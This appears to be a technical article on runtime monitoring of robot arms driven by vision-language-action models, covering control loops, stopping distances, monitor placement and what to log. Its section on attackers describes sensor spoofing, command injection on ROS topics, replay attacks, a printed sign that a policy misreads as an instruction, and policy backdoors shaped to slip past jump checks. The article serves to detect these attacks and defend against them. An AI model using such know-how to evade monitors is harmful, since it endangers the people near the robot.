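# Runtime monitoring of robots: what to log and how to detect anomalous actuation

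## How a robot turns sensing into movement

Runtime monitoring of a robot means observing its sensors, software and motors while it works, to detect unintended movement early enough for a person or a safety device to stop it. It draws on control engineering, which has long compared machines with mathematical models of how they should move. It also draws on computer security and, since neural networks began to control robots, on machine learning.

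A robot turns sensing into movement through a series of steps that engineers call the perception-to-action pipeline. Sensors produce readings, software interprets them, a planner or a neural network chooses a motion, and controllers turn that motion into electric current in the motors. Actuation is the last part of the pipeline and includes both what the software tells the motors, brakes and grippers to do and what they then do. A command is a target position, speed or torque (turning force) that software sends to a motor controller. Anomalous actuation is movement or force that the task, the command or the robot's physics does not account for. A monitor is software or hardware that watches the pipeline while it runs and raises alarms.

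### The example robot

The worked figures all use the same example robot, a seven-joint arm on a wheeled base. Its specifications are illustrative and not taken from any particular product. A joint controller updates the motors 1,000 times a second (1,000 Hz). Three colour cameras each deliver 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. The hand moves at up to 1 m/s.

A policy is a program that maps observations to actions, and it determines what the arm does. Here the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Every 0.5 s it outputs a new action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together.

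Real systems come close to these figures. The VLA in *$\pi_0$* (2024) also starts a new chunk every half second on robots that take 50 targets a second. The humanoid controller in *$\zeta_0$* (2026) takes 212 ms on average to compute a chunk from three 640 by 480 views.

### Nodes, topics and publishers

The software on such a robot usually consists of many programs that pass data to one another. Developers commonly connect them with ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the most popular frameworks for building robot applications. The basic unit of ROS 2 is the node, which groups related functions. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. A node that sends messages on a topic is a publisher, and a node that receives them is a subscriber.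 Every subscriber to a topic gets every message. On the example robot, one node publishes images, another runs the VLA and publishes action chunks, and a third subscribes to the chunks and drives the joints.

ROS 2's *Topics* explains that any number of nodes may publish on the same topic, and that a subscriber does not generally know which node sent a given message, though it can find out. Recording is easy because a recorder is just another subscriber and does not interrupt the flow of data. But unless the builder adds protection, a second program publishing on the chunk topic can move the arm exactly as the VLA does.

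### Picking up a cup

Suppose a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf. Each camera delivers a frame every 33 ms. The software also reads the arm's proprioception, which is its sense of its own body. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists the data one real arm returns 1,000 times a second: the position, velocity and torque of its joints, an estimate of the outside forces acting on it, and signals for contact and collision.

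A conventionally programmed robot would run one program to locate the cup and another to plan a path to it. Both produce results that a monitor can read, such as a position in metres or a list of joint angles. A VLA merges these steps. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical model into a visual encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, a language model that combines those numbers with the instruction, and a decoder that produces actions. The model need not compute an explicit cup position, so a monitor has little to check for plausibility until the decoder produces actions.

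*$\pi_0$* reports that these computations take 73 ms with three cameras and a desktop graphics card: 14 ms to encode the images, 32 ms to process the whole observation and 27 ms to generate the actions. Network delay adds 13 ms if the computer is not on the robot. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) cite 36.8 ms for tuned software with three cameras on the same model of card. They consider ten inferences (runs of the network) a second acceptable.

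The delay matters because the cup may move in the meantime, and chunks lengthen it. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, define observation staleness as the average time between capturing an image and executing an action based on it. If the robot executes *H* actions from each chunk and inference lasts *L* steps, the staleness is

$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

steps. Let the example robot's chunk hold a target every 20 ms, so that *H* is 25, and let inference take 100 ms, or 5 steps, while the arm keeps moving on the previous chunk. The average staleness is then 17 steps, or 340 ms, and the arm acts on the last target of each chunk 580 ms after the image that produced it. In simulation, with targets moving at only 0.1 m/s, Wen and colleagues found that a 100 ms inference delay cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%. On another it fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. A late image can therefore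 make a sound policy miss, and how often depends heavily on the task.

A trajectory controller turns the chunk into continuous motion by filling in the targets between those the chunk supplies every 20 ms, since the joint controller needs one every millisecond. The widely used *joint_trajectory_controller* from ros2_control draws straight lines between positions by default, which makes the commanded speed jump at every target. An optional setting fits a smooth curve instead. Jumps can also occur between chunks because, as Zhang and Deng (2026) point out in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a new chunk need not agree with the one still running unless the designer adds a method for joining them. Anyone setting an alarm on sudden changes of speed first has to learn which of these jumps are normal for the robot.

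Next comes the control loop, the cycle in which the controller reads the sensors and updates the motor commands. At each joint it compares the target angle *q*<sub>d</sub> with the measured angle *q*, and the target speed with the measured speed, and computes a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_d - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

The gains *K*<sub>p</sub> and *K*<sub>d</sub> are constants that set how hard the joint pulls toward its target and how strongly it damps the motion. With a *K*<sub>p</sub> of 600 N·m per radian, for example, an error of 0.01 radian (a little over half a degree) produces 6 N·m of torque. A faster loop inside the motor electronics then regulates the current that delivers the torque. If the hand hits the edge of the table on its way to the cup, the error grows and the torque grows with it until, in Zhang and Deng's account, something yields or a limit trips. The formula has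 no term that distinguishes the table from a cup the hand is supposed to press.

The joints turn, sensors called encoders report the new angles, and the next cycle begins a millisecond after the last. The fingers close on the cup. The VLA can detect whether they are holding it only from the images and joint readings it uses to generate a later chunk.

### Deadlines and jitter

A control loop must produce correct output on time. Each cycle has a deadline by which it must finish, and jitter is variation in the time at which a periodic task runs. ROS 2's *Understanding real-time programming* demonstrates a 1,000 Hz loop on Linux with a target of running at most 50 microseconds late, or 5% of its period. In one run the average lateness was about 20 microseconds, but the worst was 2.75 ms, nearly three periods. The cause was probably the standard Linux scheduler, which does not guarantee that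 an urgent task runs on time. Because an average hides such delays, a timing monitor must also record the worst case.

The effect of a late cycle on the arm depends on the hardware. According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the network round trip, the user's control program and the robot's own processing must together take less than 1 ms. When they take longer, the arm drops the packet. If the packet held a motion command, the arm extrapolates from its previous targets, and if it held torques, the arm reuses the last ones. After 20 dropped packets in a row, the arm stops. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers about 2 cm in those 20 ms, along a path that no program sent, so a log of the software's commands does not fully match the commands the motors followed.

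### Why slow and fast layers need different monitors

At full speed, the example robot's hand travels very different distances between one update and the next, depending on the layer.

| Layer | Time between updates | Hand travel at 1 m/s | What a monitor can check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | 500 ms | 50 cm | Is this the right cup, and is it in the hand? |
| Cameras | 33 ms | 3.3 cm | Are the hand and the cup where they should be? |
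| Joint controller | 1 ms | 1 mm | Does each joint follow its target, within its limits of speed and torque? |

A check that runs once per chunk misses up to 500 control cycles. During that time, as Zhang and Deng note, only the joint controllers respond to a disturbance, and they hold the commanded positions whether or not that is the right response. The fast layer therefore needs its own monitor, which does a small, fixed amount of arithmetic on a few dozen numbers and always finishes on time. This monitor can catch a runaway joint within a few milliseconds, but it can't detect that the arm is holding the wrong cup or no cup.

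Checking the upper layers requires images and usually another neural network, which takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to run. Running this check inside the control loop would make the loop miss its deadlines. The monitor therefore runs alongside the controller at a slower rate, and its alarms come later.

An ordinary ROS 2 node is also a poor place to run the fast monitor. Casini and colleagues show that in the releases from 2020 to 2024, a node's default scheduler collected waiting work in rounds, ran each function at most once per round no matter how many messages had arrived, and never interrupted a function that had started. A slow function in the same program could therefore delay a check that should have run every millisecond.

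The fast layer can be a learned model, like the slower ones. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid with three layers. The first reasons slowly about goals, the second outputs joint targets at 200 Hz, and the third controls balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. The third layer is also a neural network, with 10 million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A builder who monitors such a robot cannot assume that its fastest layer follows a formula like the one above.

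### Three causes, one symptom

Anomalous actuation has three broad causes. A fault occurs when something breaks, wears or drifts, such as a worn gearbox, an encoder whose readings slowly shift, or a control loop that runs late. A policy error is a wrong decision by software that works as its designers built it. For example, the hand closes beside the cup, and the arm still moves to the shelf with the hand empty. An attack is deliberate interference, such as feeding the robot false sensor readings (spoofing), injecting commands or altering the model. An attacker could alter the model by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

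Now let the arm swing wide on its way to the cup, so that the hand passes 10 cm to one side.

An encoder fault can put the arm in the wrong place while the log shows the command and measurement in agreement. With the hand 0.8 m from the shoulder, a shoulder encoder error of 0.125 radian, about 7 degrees, puts the hand 10 cm off. The log doesn't show this error because the controller drives the encoder reading to the target, whatever the arm's true position. The command and measurement also agree when a policy mistakes a reflection for a cup, because the joints accurately follow a bad path. The same happens when an attacker adds 0.125 radian to the encoder signal or publishes a false trajectory.

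| What went wrong | Command and encoder reading | Where the discrepancy shows |
|---|---|---|
| The shoulder encoder drifted | Agree | Encoder against a camera's view of the arm |
| The policy misplaced the cup | Agree | Path against the cup in the image |
| An attacker falsified the encoder signal | Agree | Encoder against camera, as with drift |
| An attacker injected a trajectory | Agree | Commands received against chunks the VLA published |
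| An attacker altered the model | Agree | Path against the cup, and the model file against an approved copy |

The check built into ros2_control's trajectory controller would raise no alarm in any of these cases. It can abort a movement and hold position when a joint strays too far from its commanded path (0.05 radian in the documentation's sample settings), but here the encoders show every joint on its path. Some faults do appear in the joint controller's own data. For example, a stiff gearbox raises the torque needed for a familiar movement. But a monitor that uses only those data can miss other faults.

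Researchers have met the same problem in other computer-controlled machines. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that an adversary can design an attack to mimic a fault, and that the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. According to *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a fault calls for repair, whereas after an attack the equipment may be sound and only appear faulty. In that case, replacing a working encoder would not remove the intruder from the network.

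*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (2026), which studies small-scale power sources such as solar installations, attributes the failure of earlier methods to their reliance on physical laws and measurements alone, and combines those measurements with software logs. Its five case studies all come from the power sector, so they do not show how well the method would work on a robot arm, but the table above suggests that robots also need both kinds of data. Drift and spoofing leave identical traces in the encoder and the camera, and only a record of who sent what over the robot's network could distinguish them. A monitor therefore needs signals from several layers: what the VLA published, what the controller received, what the joints reported, and at least one view of the arm that does not depend on the joints' own sensors.

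## Deciding what must be detected, and how fast

The builder of a monitor first lists the movements that could injure someone or break something. For each movement, the builder then identifies which signal shows it first and how much time that signal leaves to respond.

The cup task has a short list of hazards. The hand can strike a person who steps close, trap someone's fingers against the shelf, or knock over whatever already stands there. The arm can start moving while a person is reaching past it, and the base can roll while the arm is extended. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of ISO's standard for industrial robots, is a good check on such a list. It has an annex of significant hazards, and its safety functions include speed monitoring, monitored standstill and protection from unexpected start-up. But it excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform and use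 in places open to the public, so anyone who puts a wheeled arm in a home has to work out those hazards separately.

These movements first appear in different signals. Before the hand strikes a person, the joint data may look normal, and only a sensor that covers the person can detect the danger. Trapped fingers raise joint torques within milliseconds, while cameras are slower and the hand may block their view. If an arm starts unexpectedly, its joint speed is nonzero when it should be still.

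### The stopping distance

Once a harmful movement begins, the hand keeps going while the monitor detects it, while the stop signal travels and while the arm brakes. At speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the hand covers

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{signal}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *t*<sub>detect</sub> is the detection delay, from the start of the anomaly to the alarm, and *t*<sub>signal</sub> is the time from the alarm until braking starts. Suppose the example robot's hand moves at 1 m/s, detection takes 0.1 s, signalling takes 0.02 s, and the hand brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 0.12 m before braking starts and 0.10 m while braking, for a total of 0.22 m.

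That stopping distance is acceptable in open space but far too long when the hand is 5 cm from a stack of plates. A faster detector would not prevent a collision, because braking alone takes 10 cm. Moving more slowly would help because braking distance falls with the square of speed. At 0.25 m/s, the same detector and brakes stop the hand in 3.6 cm.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested a much slower monitor, which showed the robot's images to a general vision-language model and asked whether the task was failing. Each check took 2.34 s. At 1 m/s, the arm would travel 2.36 m before braking and 0.10 m while braking, for a stopping distance of about 2.46 m. If the hand stays within 0.8 m of the shoulder, no straight path is longer than 1.6 m, so the collision is over before the arm begins to brake, and the monitor can only report it.

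A slow monitor can still prevent harm that develops slowly, such as a robot putting the wrong cup on the shelf. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses a fast statistical check to detect erratic movement and a language model, which took 14 s on average to reply, to detect lack of progress. The paper argues that lack of progress needs no urgent intervention. Li and colleagues similarly separate reasoning monitors, which run about once a second and which they consider poorly suited to fast collisions, from physical limits enforced about 100 times a second.

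Computing time is only part of the detection delay. A small learned monitor can finish a check in a millisecond and still need many checks before it raises an alarm. In one comparison in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), two learned monitors raised alarms a median of 10 and 25 steps after the failure began. At the example robot's 20 ms per target, those delays would be 0.2 and 0.5 s, giving stopping distances of 0.32 and 0.62 m. The delay used in the formula should be measured from the start of the failure and include any time spent collecting data and sending it over a network.

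Where people are at risk, reaction times should be based on the worst case, not the typical delay. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the main functional-safety standards require reaction times to include worst-case execution times and the effects of hardware faults.

### When the obstacle is a person

The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, adds the person's own approach. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out its protective separation distance:

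$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, *S*<sub>r</sub> how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> its braking distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it, and the two *Z* terms cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot are. The default walking speed is 1.6 m/s.

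For the example robot, *S*<sub>r</sub> and *S*<sub>s</sub> are the 0.12 m and 0.10 m worked out above. The person walks 0.51 m during the 0.12 s of reaction and the 0.2 s of braking. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is 0.73 m away, plus the allowances. With the 2.34 s detector, the distance is 6.6 m, which is longer than many rooms.

Published separation distances vary widely, and some are questionable. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 400 ms to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m, before allowances for sensing the person, for a larger arm that moves at 5 m/s and is assumed to stop in 100 ms and 50 mm. Braking steadily from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms would take 250 mm, five times as far, so the assumed distance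 does not fit the assumed speed. Stopping distance should be measured on the robot itself, at its working speed and with its load. ISO's standard has a mandatory annex on that measurement.

### When contact is part of the task

Some tasks bring the robot's hand too close to people for it to stop before contact, and the alternative is to make contact harmless. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the ISO method, which converts a limit on the energy transferred in an impact into a maximum speed. That speed depends on the force a body region can bear, the region's stiffness, and the effective masses of the robot and person. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that the current standard limits force for broad contact surfaces and pressure for sharp edges. The standard also treats pushing and clamping separately, because a person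 who is only pushed can move away.

Clamping leaves very little time to detect contact. Suppose that fingers caught against the shelf behave like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and must not bear more than 100 N. (Both numbers are illustrative, not design limits.) The robot's hand may travel 4 mm after contact. At 0.1 m/s, braking uses 1 mm, and the hand covers the remaining 3 mm in 30 ms. Signalling takes 20 ms, which leaves 10 ms to detect the contact. At 0.25 m/s, braking alone takes more than 6 mm, so no monitor is fast enough. Only a check on joint torque or contact force in the fast layer can detect contact in time, and only if the arm is already moving slowly.

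### What an attacker can reach

If a monitor must detect anomalies caused by tampering, its signals must be trustworthy as well as timely. Whether a signal can be trusted depends on how deeply the attacker has compromised the robot.

At the shallowest level, the attacker changes only what a sensor perceives. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites attacks that disturb gyroscopes with sound and cameras with lasers. The attacker has not broken into any software, so the logs and network messages are still accurate records, even though the commands in them respond to a false reading. Sensors that work on a different physical principle usually stay trustworthy too, and how many must do so depends on the check. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) shows, in a formal model of a vehicle, that voting among three speed sensors keeps it safe if the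 attacker controls at most one of them. Li and colleagues describe a variant in which someone places a printed sign in the workspace and the VLA takes the text for an instruction. In that case every sensor reports correctly, but the policy misinterprets what they report.

An attacker who can send messages on the robot's network can forge readings without touching a sensor. Quinonez and colleagues did this on a small car running ROS, using a program that published a false image on the camera's topic faster than the camera published real ones, and so overwrote them. A recorder subscribed to that topic would have stored the forgeries. The joint readings stay trustworthy if they reach the controller over separate wiring, and so do messages that carry a cryptographic signature. In *Certified Control* (2021), a design for autonomous vehicles, the sensor units sign their readings so that other software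 cannot fake them. A signed message also needs a time stamp or counter, because an attacker can resend readings that were once genuine. *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Akowuah and Kong, covers these replay attacks. It also covers attacks that alter a command on its way to the motor, so the software's record of what it sent may not match what the motor received.

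An attacker who controls the main computer can falsify anything that passes through it, including the logs, the joint states it forwards and any message signed with a key it holds. Only signals measured and stored by separate hardware can still be trusted, such as current and encoder readings inside the motor electronics, or readings from a laser scanner wired to a safety controller. A safety controller is a separate, simpler controller that can limit or stop the robot whatever the main software commands.

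When the policy itself has been altered, every sensor reading and logged command may be genuine, but the decision behind the commands is not, and the policy's own confidence scores are no longer a safe guide. Li and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by a particular starting posture of the joints, so the camera images contain nothing unusual. Another backdoor adds a drift to the action chunk that begins and ends with zero speed and zero acceleration, so it passes checks for sudden jumps. To catch such behaviour, a monitor has to compare the arm's path with limits and task rules set outside the policy.

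An attacker who controls the main computer can usually also send network messages and replace the model file. But an attacker can alter a policy without access to the robot by poisoning the policy's training data.

### Where to place the monitor

A monitor is easiest to place in the main software, where it can read the images, the instruction and the action chunks. If it runs in parallel with the controller, it need not slow the robot down. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) finished 95% of its checks within 27.57 ms but delayed the controller by only 0.008 ms. However, a command can take effect before the monitor has finished checking it. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) also warns that a software-only monitor fails if an attacker compromises the operating system it runs on.

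A monitor that runs just before motor commands are sent can hold a command back. Quinonez and colleagues put SAVIOR, which compares a vehicle's movement with a physical model, at this point in a drone's firmware, where it used about 5.4% of the processor time. In their examples, it raised alarms 0.2 s after an attack on the drone and 0.1 s after an attack on a car. With those delays, the example robot, at its speed and braking, would have stopping distances of 0.32 m and 0.22 m.

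The designers were mainly concerned with outside attacks such as false GPS signals, which cannot bypass a monitor in this position. If software modules might be compromised, they write, the monitor would have to read each sensor directly and be the only module allowed to send commands to the rotors. Otherwise, the monitor may be comparing forged data with other forged data, and it may detect an attack but fail to stop it because another module can also command the rotors.

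A monitor can be isolated from the robot's other software without a second computer. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) runs a drone's programs in partitions kept apart by seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and permits only predefined, monitored communication between them. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* moves the command checks into a protected area of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot alter. Both approaches protect the monitor from a compromised program, but not from a failure of the processor or power supply it shares with the robot.

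Separate hardware with its own sensors gives the strongest protection, but many systems called separate still rely on the robot for some of their data. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a safety system built at NIST, the US standards institute, that locates people with its own laser scanners but takes the robot's position and speed from the robot itself. If a shoulder encoder drifted, the calculated separation distance would be wrong too. Preventing this requires a second set of encoders or external sensors that track the arm.

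### What independence costs

An independent monitor needs extra sensors, wiring and a computer, and keeping it calibrated takes work. It also has less information about the task unless it interprets the scene itself, which *Certified Control* argues would make it too complex to verify. For example, a lidar monitor would have to filter out falling snow. The paper instead proposes that the main software submit signed sensor readings as evidence that an action is safe, and that the monitor check this evidence. This keeps the monitor simple, but the sensors and actuators must still be trusted.

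Because every command must go through the monitor to reach the motors, the monitor is also a single point of failure. A crash or a false alarm stops the robot, and the check delays every command. It makes sense for the independent monitor to cover only the few hazards that need it, with simple rules, and to leave questions about the task to the main software.

The table below shows that division for the example robot. The times assume that signalling takes 0.02 s and that the robot brakes at 5 m/s². The row for an approaching person leaves out the allowances *C* and *Z*.

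| Hazard | Detect within | Suitable location |
|---|---|---|
| A command exceeds a joint's speed or torque limit | 1 ms, before the motors act on it | Just before the motor commands |
| The hand traps fingers while moving at 0.1 m/s | 10 ms | Safety controller with its own torque or force readings |
| The hand leaves its path at 1 m/s, 0.22 m from an obstacle | 0.1 s | Just before the motor commands, with a separate position sensor if drift or attack is a concern |
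| A person 1 m away walks toward the hand as it approaches at 1 m/s | 0.2 s | Safety controller with its own scanner |
| The hand holds the wrong cup, or none | A few seconds, before the next step of the task | Main software, using the cameras |

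## Choosing the signals to record

A monitor can raise an alarm from a single signal, but finding the cause usually takes several, as with the arm that swung wide of the cup. The builder therefore has to record more signals than the monitor checks, so that the log contains evidence of each likely cause.

### The command chain

Each arm movement involves five position values: the target the VLA outputs, the target the robot's software sends, the target the joint controller receives, the target the controller executes after applying its own limits, and the position the encoders measure. In a properly working robot, the five nearly match. When they don't, the problem lies where a value first differs from the one before it.

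These illustrative log entries, in radians, show how different problems would appear at a moment in the cup task when the shoulder should be at 0.400.

| What happened | Intended | Sent | Received | Executed | Measured | First break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software limit cut an excessive target | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | Intended to sent |
| An attacker altered the command on the network | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Sent to received |
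| The network lost the command and the arm extrapolated | 0.400 | 0.400 | none | 0.398 | 0.398 | Sent to received |
| The joint controller applied its own speed limit | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.380 | Received to executed |
| The arm pressed against the shelf | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Executed to measured |
| The shoulder encoder drifted | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | None |

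Neither encoder drift nor a policy's mistake about where the cup is causes a mismatch between commanded and measured motion, so detecting either one requires camera images of the arm and the cup.

Small differences between a joint's target and measured positions are normal. A joint that turns at 1 radian per second and trails its target by 5 ms is always 0.005 radian behind, so a difference is anomalous only if it is larger than the robot's usual lag would produce.

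Each component has to log the version of the command it handled. If the main software writes both the "sent" and the "received" values, they will match even when someone has altered the message in between. Logs made for training can be misleading in a similar way. *I3L* (2026) describes robots that learn from a person who takes over when the policy goes wrong. Its data from a Franka arm include seven measured joint angles, but for the gripper they contain only the last command and a constant zero in place of the speed. A monitor that compared the gripper's command with this recorded value would detect no difference even if the fingers had jammed.

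*I3L* keeps the policy's proposed action separate from the command the robot executed, and it labels the periods when a person was in control. Without that label, a takeover would look like an injected command, because the arm's movement differs from the one the policy proposed.

Software between the policy and the joint controller can also change a command. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for evaluating robots in which programs called guards review each action before the robot executes it. A guard can modify an action, for example by clipping it to the robot's limits, or reject it and end the trial. The framework can also abandon the rest of a chunk and run the policy again on newer observations. For each trial, it records the configuration, every observation given to the policy, every chunk and the reason the trial ended. These records alone would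 not show which part of a chunk the robot executed or what a guard changed. On the example robot, each logged command should therefore include its chunk number, its position in the chunk and the name of any guard that altered it.

Comparing the executed command with the measured movement shows how the surroundings affected the robot. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), which tests VLAs in simulation, records the issued action, the robot's pose and the disturbance at every step, and can therefore split the camera's motion into commanded and uncommanded parts. On a real robot the disturbance isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to estimate it from the executed command and the measured movement.

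### What to record at each layer

The command chain covers only the joints. The table adds the other layers, with rates for the example robot.

| Layer | What to record | Rate | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Frames, exposure time | 30 Hz, then a selection | A misplaced hand or cup, a blocked or frozen camera |
| Calibration | Lens parameters, camera positions, joint zero points | At start-up and at each change | False disagreement between cameras and encoders |
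| Policy input | The exact images, joint readings and instruction | 2 Hz | Old or swapped images, altered instructions |
| Policy output | The whole chunk, random seed, internal scores | 2 Hz | Erratic or unfamiliar decisions |
| Plan, if there is one | Object positions, confidence, chosen path | Each new plan | A perception error that led to a bad path |
| Commands | Targets as sent, received and executed | 1,000 Hz | Lost, altered, injected or limited commands |
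| Joints | Position, speed, current, torque, temperature | 1,000 Hz | Collisions, wear, overheating, runaway motion |
| Safety controller | Mode, stop requests and their source, brake state | At each change, plus once a second | Why the arm stopped, or why it failed to |
| Operator | Button presses, takeovers, changes of mode | Each event | Movement that a person caused |
| Versions | Software, model and configuration | At start-up and at each change | An unapproved or faulty update |
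| Timing | Start and end of each control cycle, lost packets | 1,000 Hz | Missed deadlines |

Sensor data are most useful in raw form. *Boxi* (2025), a set of sensors for research robots, runs only the sensor drivers during recording and prioritises raw data. This limits artefacts and allows the data to be processed differently later.

Camera calibration data relate points in an image to points in the room. *MolmoB0T* (2026) records each camera's intrinsic parameters, which describe its lens and image sensor, and its extrinsic parameters, which give its position and direction. If a knock tilts a camera by 1 degree, an object 1 m away appears to move 1.7 cm, and the monitor may wrongly report a fault in the arm. *Boxi* lists time and temperature as reasons for calibration to change, so the log should include the date and temperature of each camera's last calibration.

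The images that reach the policy may differ from those that leave the cameras. Software crops and shrinks them, and a configuration error can send the wrist camera's image to the head camera's input. The builder should therefore record the images as the model receives them. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, includes a wrapper that checks how cameras map to the model's inputs and can return a record of the transformed input. The builder should also record the instruction as the model receives it, including any words that software added to the user's request.

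An investigator can see what the policy decided from the recorded chunk, but also needs the random seed to reproduce that decision, since many VLAs start each chunk from random numbers and can produce different chunks from identical input. Storing the random numbers themselves avoids relying on the same generator later, and they take no more space than the chunk. If the policy is a general-purpose language model, as in Leet and colleagues' tests, it may instead call tools, such as one that moves the arm to a given place. Each call generates a series of actions, so the log should include both the call and the actions.

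A conventionally programmed robot has more to record between the camera and the plan. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) presents a system that logs which vision methods it tries and in what order, their intermediate results, and the low confidence that makes it switch methods. If the robot reached beside a glass cup, this log could show that the first method had failed and the second had returned a low-confidence result. The paper's hypothesis is that such logs increase trust, particularly with transparent objects, but their immediate benefit for monitoring is that engineers can tell a perception error from a planning error.

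Some columns of joint data may be less independent than they appear. *I3L* estimates the arm's joint speeds from consecutive position readings, so the speeds cannot be used to check the positions. Likewise, on robots that compute torque from motor current, the torque values cannot be used to check the current readings. The log's description should state how the robot obtains each value and in what unit. *Labference* also stores the control frequency and the units of each action.

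Operator input is easy to overlook. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame on his arms. Investigators who did not know the script then tried to work out what had happened from interviews and a log of 12 values a second. Every logged value dropped to zero when the wearer fell, clear evidence that the power had failed. The log also showed no arm movement during an earlier scuffle, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of it. Without that record of what the wearer was trying to do, the investigators could not be confident that he had not pushed his colleague.

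The zeros were clear evidence in that case because all the values dropped to zero at the same time. A single zero could mean that the joint was still, that its sensor had failed or, as with *I3L*'s gripper speed, that nobody had measured the value. Missing values therefore need a marker other than zero.

To identify file versions, the log can store a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. *Labference* stores hashes of its assets with all random seeds and settings. On the example robot, logging a hash of the model file at every start-up would show whether the VLA that moved the arm was the approved one.

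All these choices require someone to list the signals in advance. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the Robotic Black Box, which records only the topics and message types its user has configured. It would miss commands that an intruder sent on an unlisted topic. The log should therefore also include the list of running nodes and the publishers on each topic, updated whenever either changes.

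### Time stamps and clocks

Comparing two signals requires their values from the same moment, and different computers in a robot often keep slightly different time. Suppose the camera computer's clock runs 20 ms behind the joint controller's, while the hand moves at 1 m/s. The camera photographs the hand at 10.000 s and stamps the image 9.980 s. The monitor looks up the joint angles for 9.980 s, when the hand was 2 cm further back, and finds a 2 cm disagreement between camera and encoders:

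$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t = 1\ \text{m/s} \times 0.020\ \text{s} = 0.02\ \text{m}$$

The arm is working correctly, but at 0.8 m from the shoulder, 2 cm corresponds to 0.025 radian, a fifth of the encoder error that put the hand 10 cm off.

Moving the arm can distinguish a clock error from a constant encoder error. A clock error causes a false disagreement that grows with speed, changes sign when the arm reverses and vanishes when it stops, whereas a constant encoder error remains when the arm is still.

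The computers have to keep correcting their clocks against a common reference over the network, because clocks that are set only once drift apart. If one clock gains 20 parts per million on the other, which is ordinary for an inexpensive quartz crystal, they differ by 20 ms after about 17 minutes. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Precision Time Protocol, a standard method for making these corrections, can reduce the variation between machines to around 100 microseconds. A part moving at 1 m/s travels 0.1 mm in that time.

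The article's other figures come from mobile robots and vehicles, where the errors are much larger. A 40 ms offset between a camera and a motion sensor produced position errors of up to 10 m in a system that tracked its own movement. When two machines' clocks differed by 849 ms, a speed of 6.30 m/s appeared to be 2.34 m/s. An arm on a fixed base would not accumulate errors in this way, but the example robot also has wheels, so it could.

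Sensor readings will falsely disagree, even with perfectly synchronised clocks, if the software timestamps a camera frame only when it arrives. If exposure and transfer take 30 ms, a hand moving at 1 m/s has moved 3 cm by then. The log should therefore record both the acquisition time, when the sensor took the reading, and the arrival time, when the recording computer received it. Checks should compare readings by acquisition time. A delay between the two times that lengthens during a shift is a fault.

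Recorded arrival times also have to be precise, because a busy program may not read a message until milliseconds after it arrives. *Boxi*'s developers modified one computer's operating-system kernel so that the kernel itself could timestamp readings accurately. Timing problems also occur in simulation. In *Knocked Off Course*, the images lag the simulated robot by one step, and the measurements of camera motion have to account for that lag.

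### How much data this makes

Each joint of the example robot has eight values to log: three versions of its target position (sent, received and executed), and its measured position, speed, current, torque and temperature. At 4 bytes each, 1,000 times a second, seven joints make

$$7 \times 8 \times 4 \times 1{,}000 = 224{,}000\ \text{bytes/s}$$

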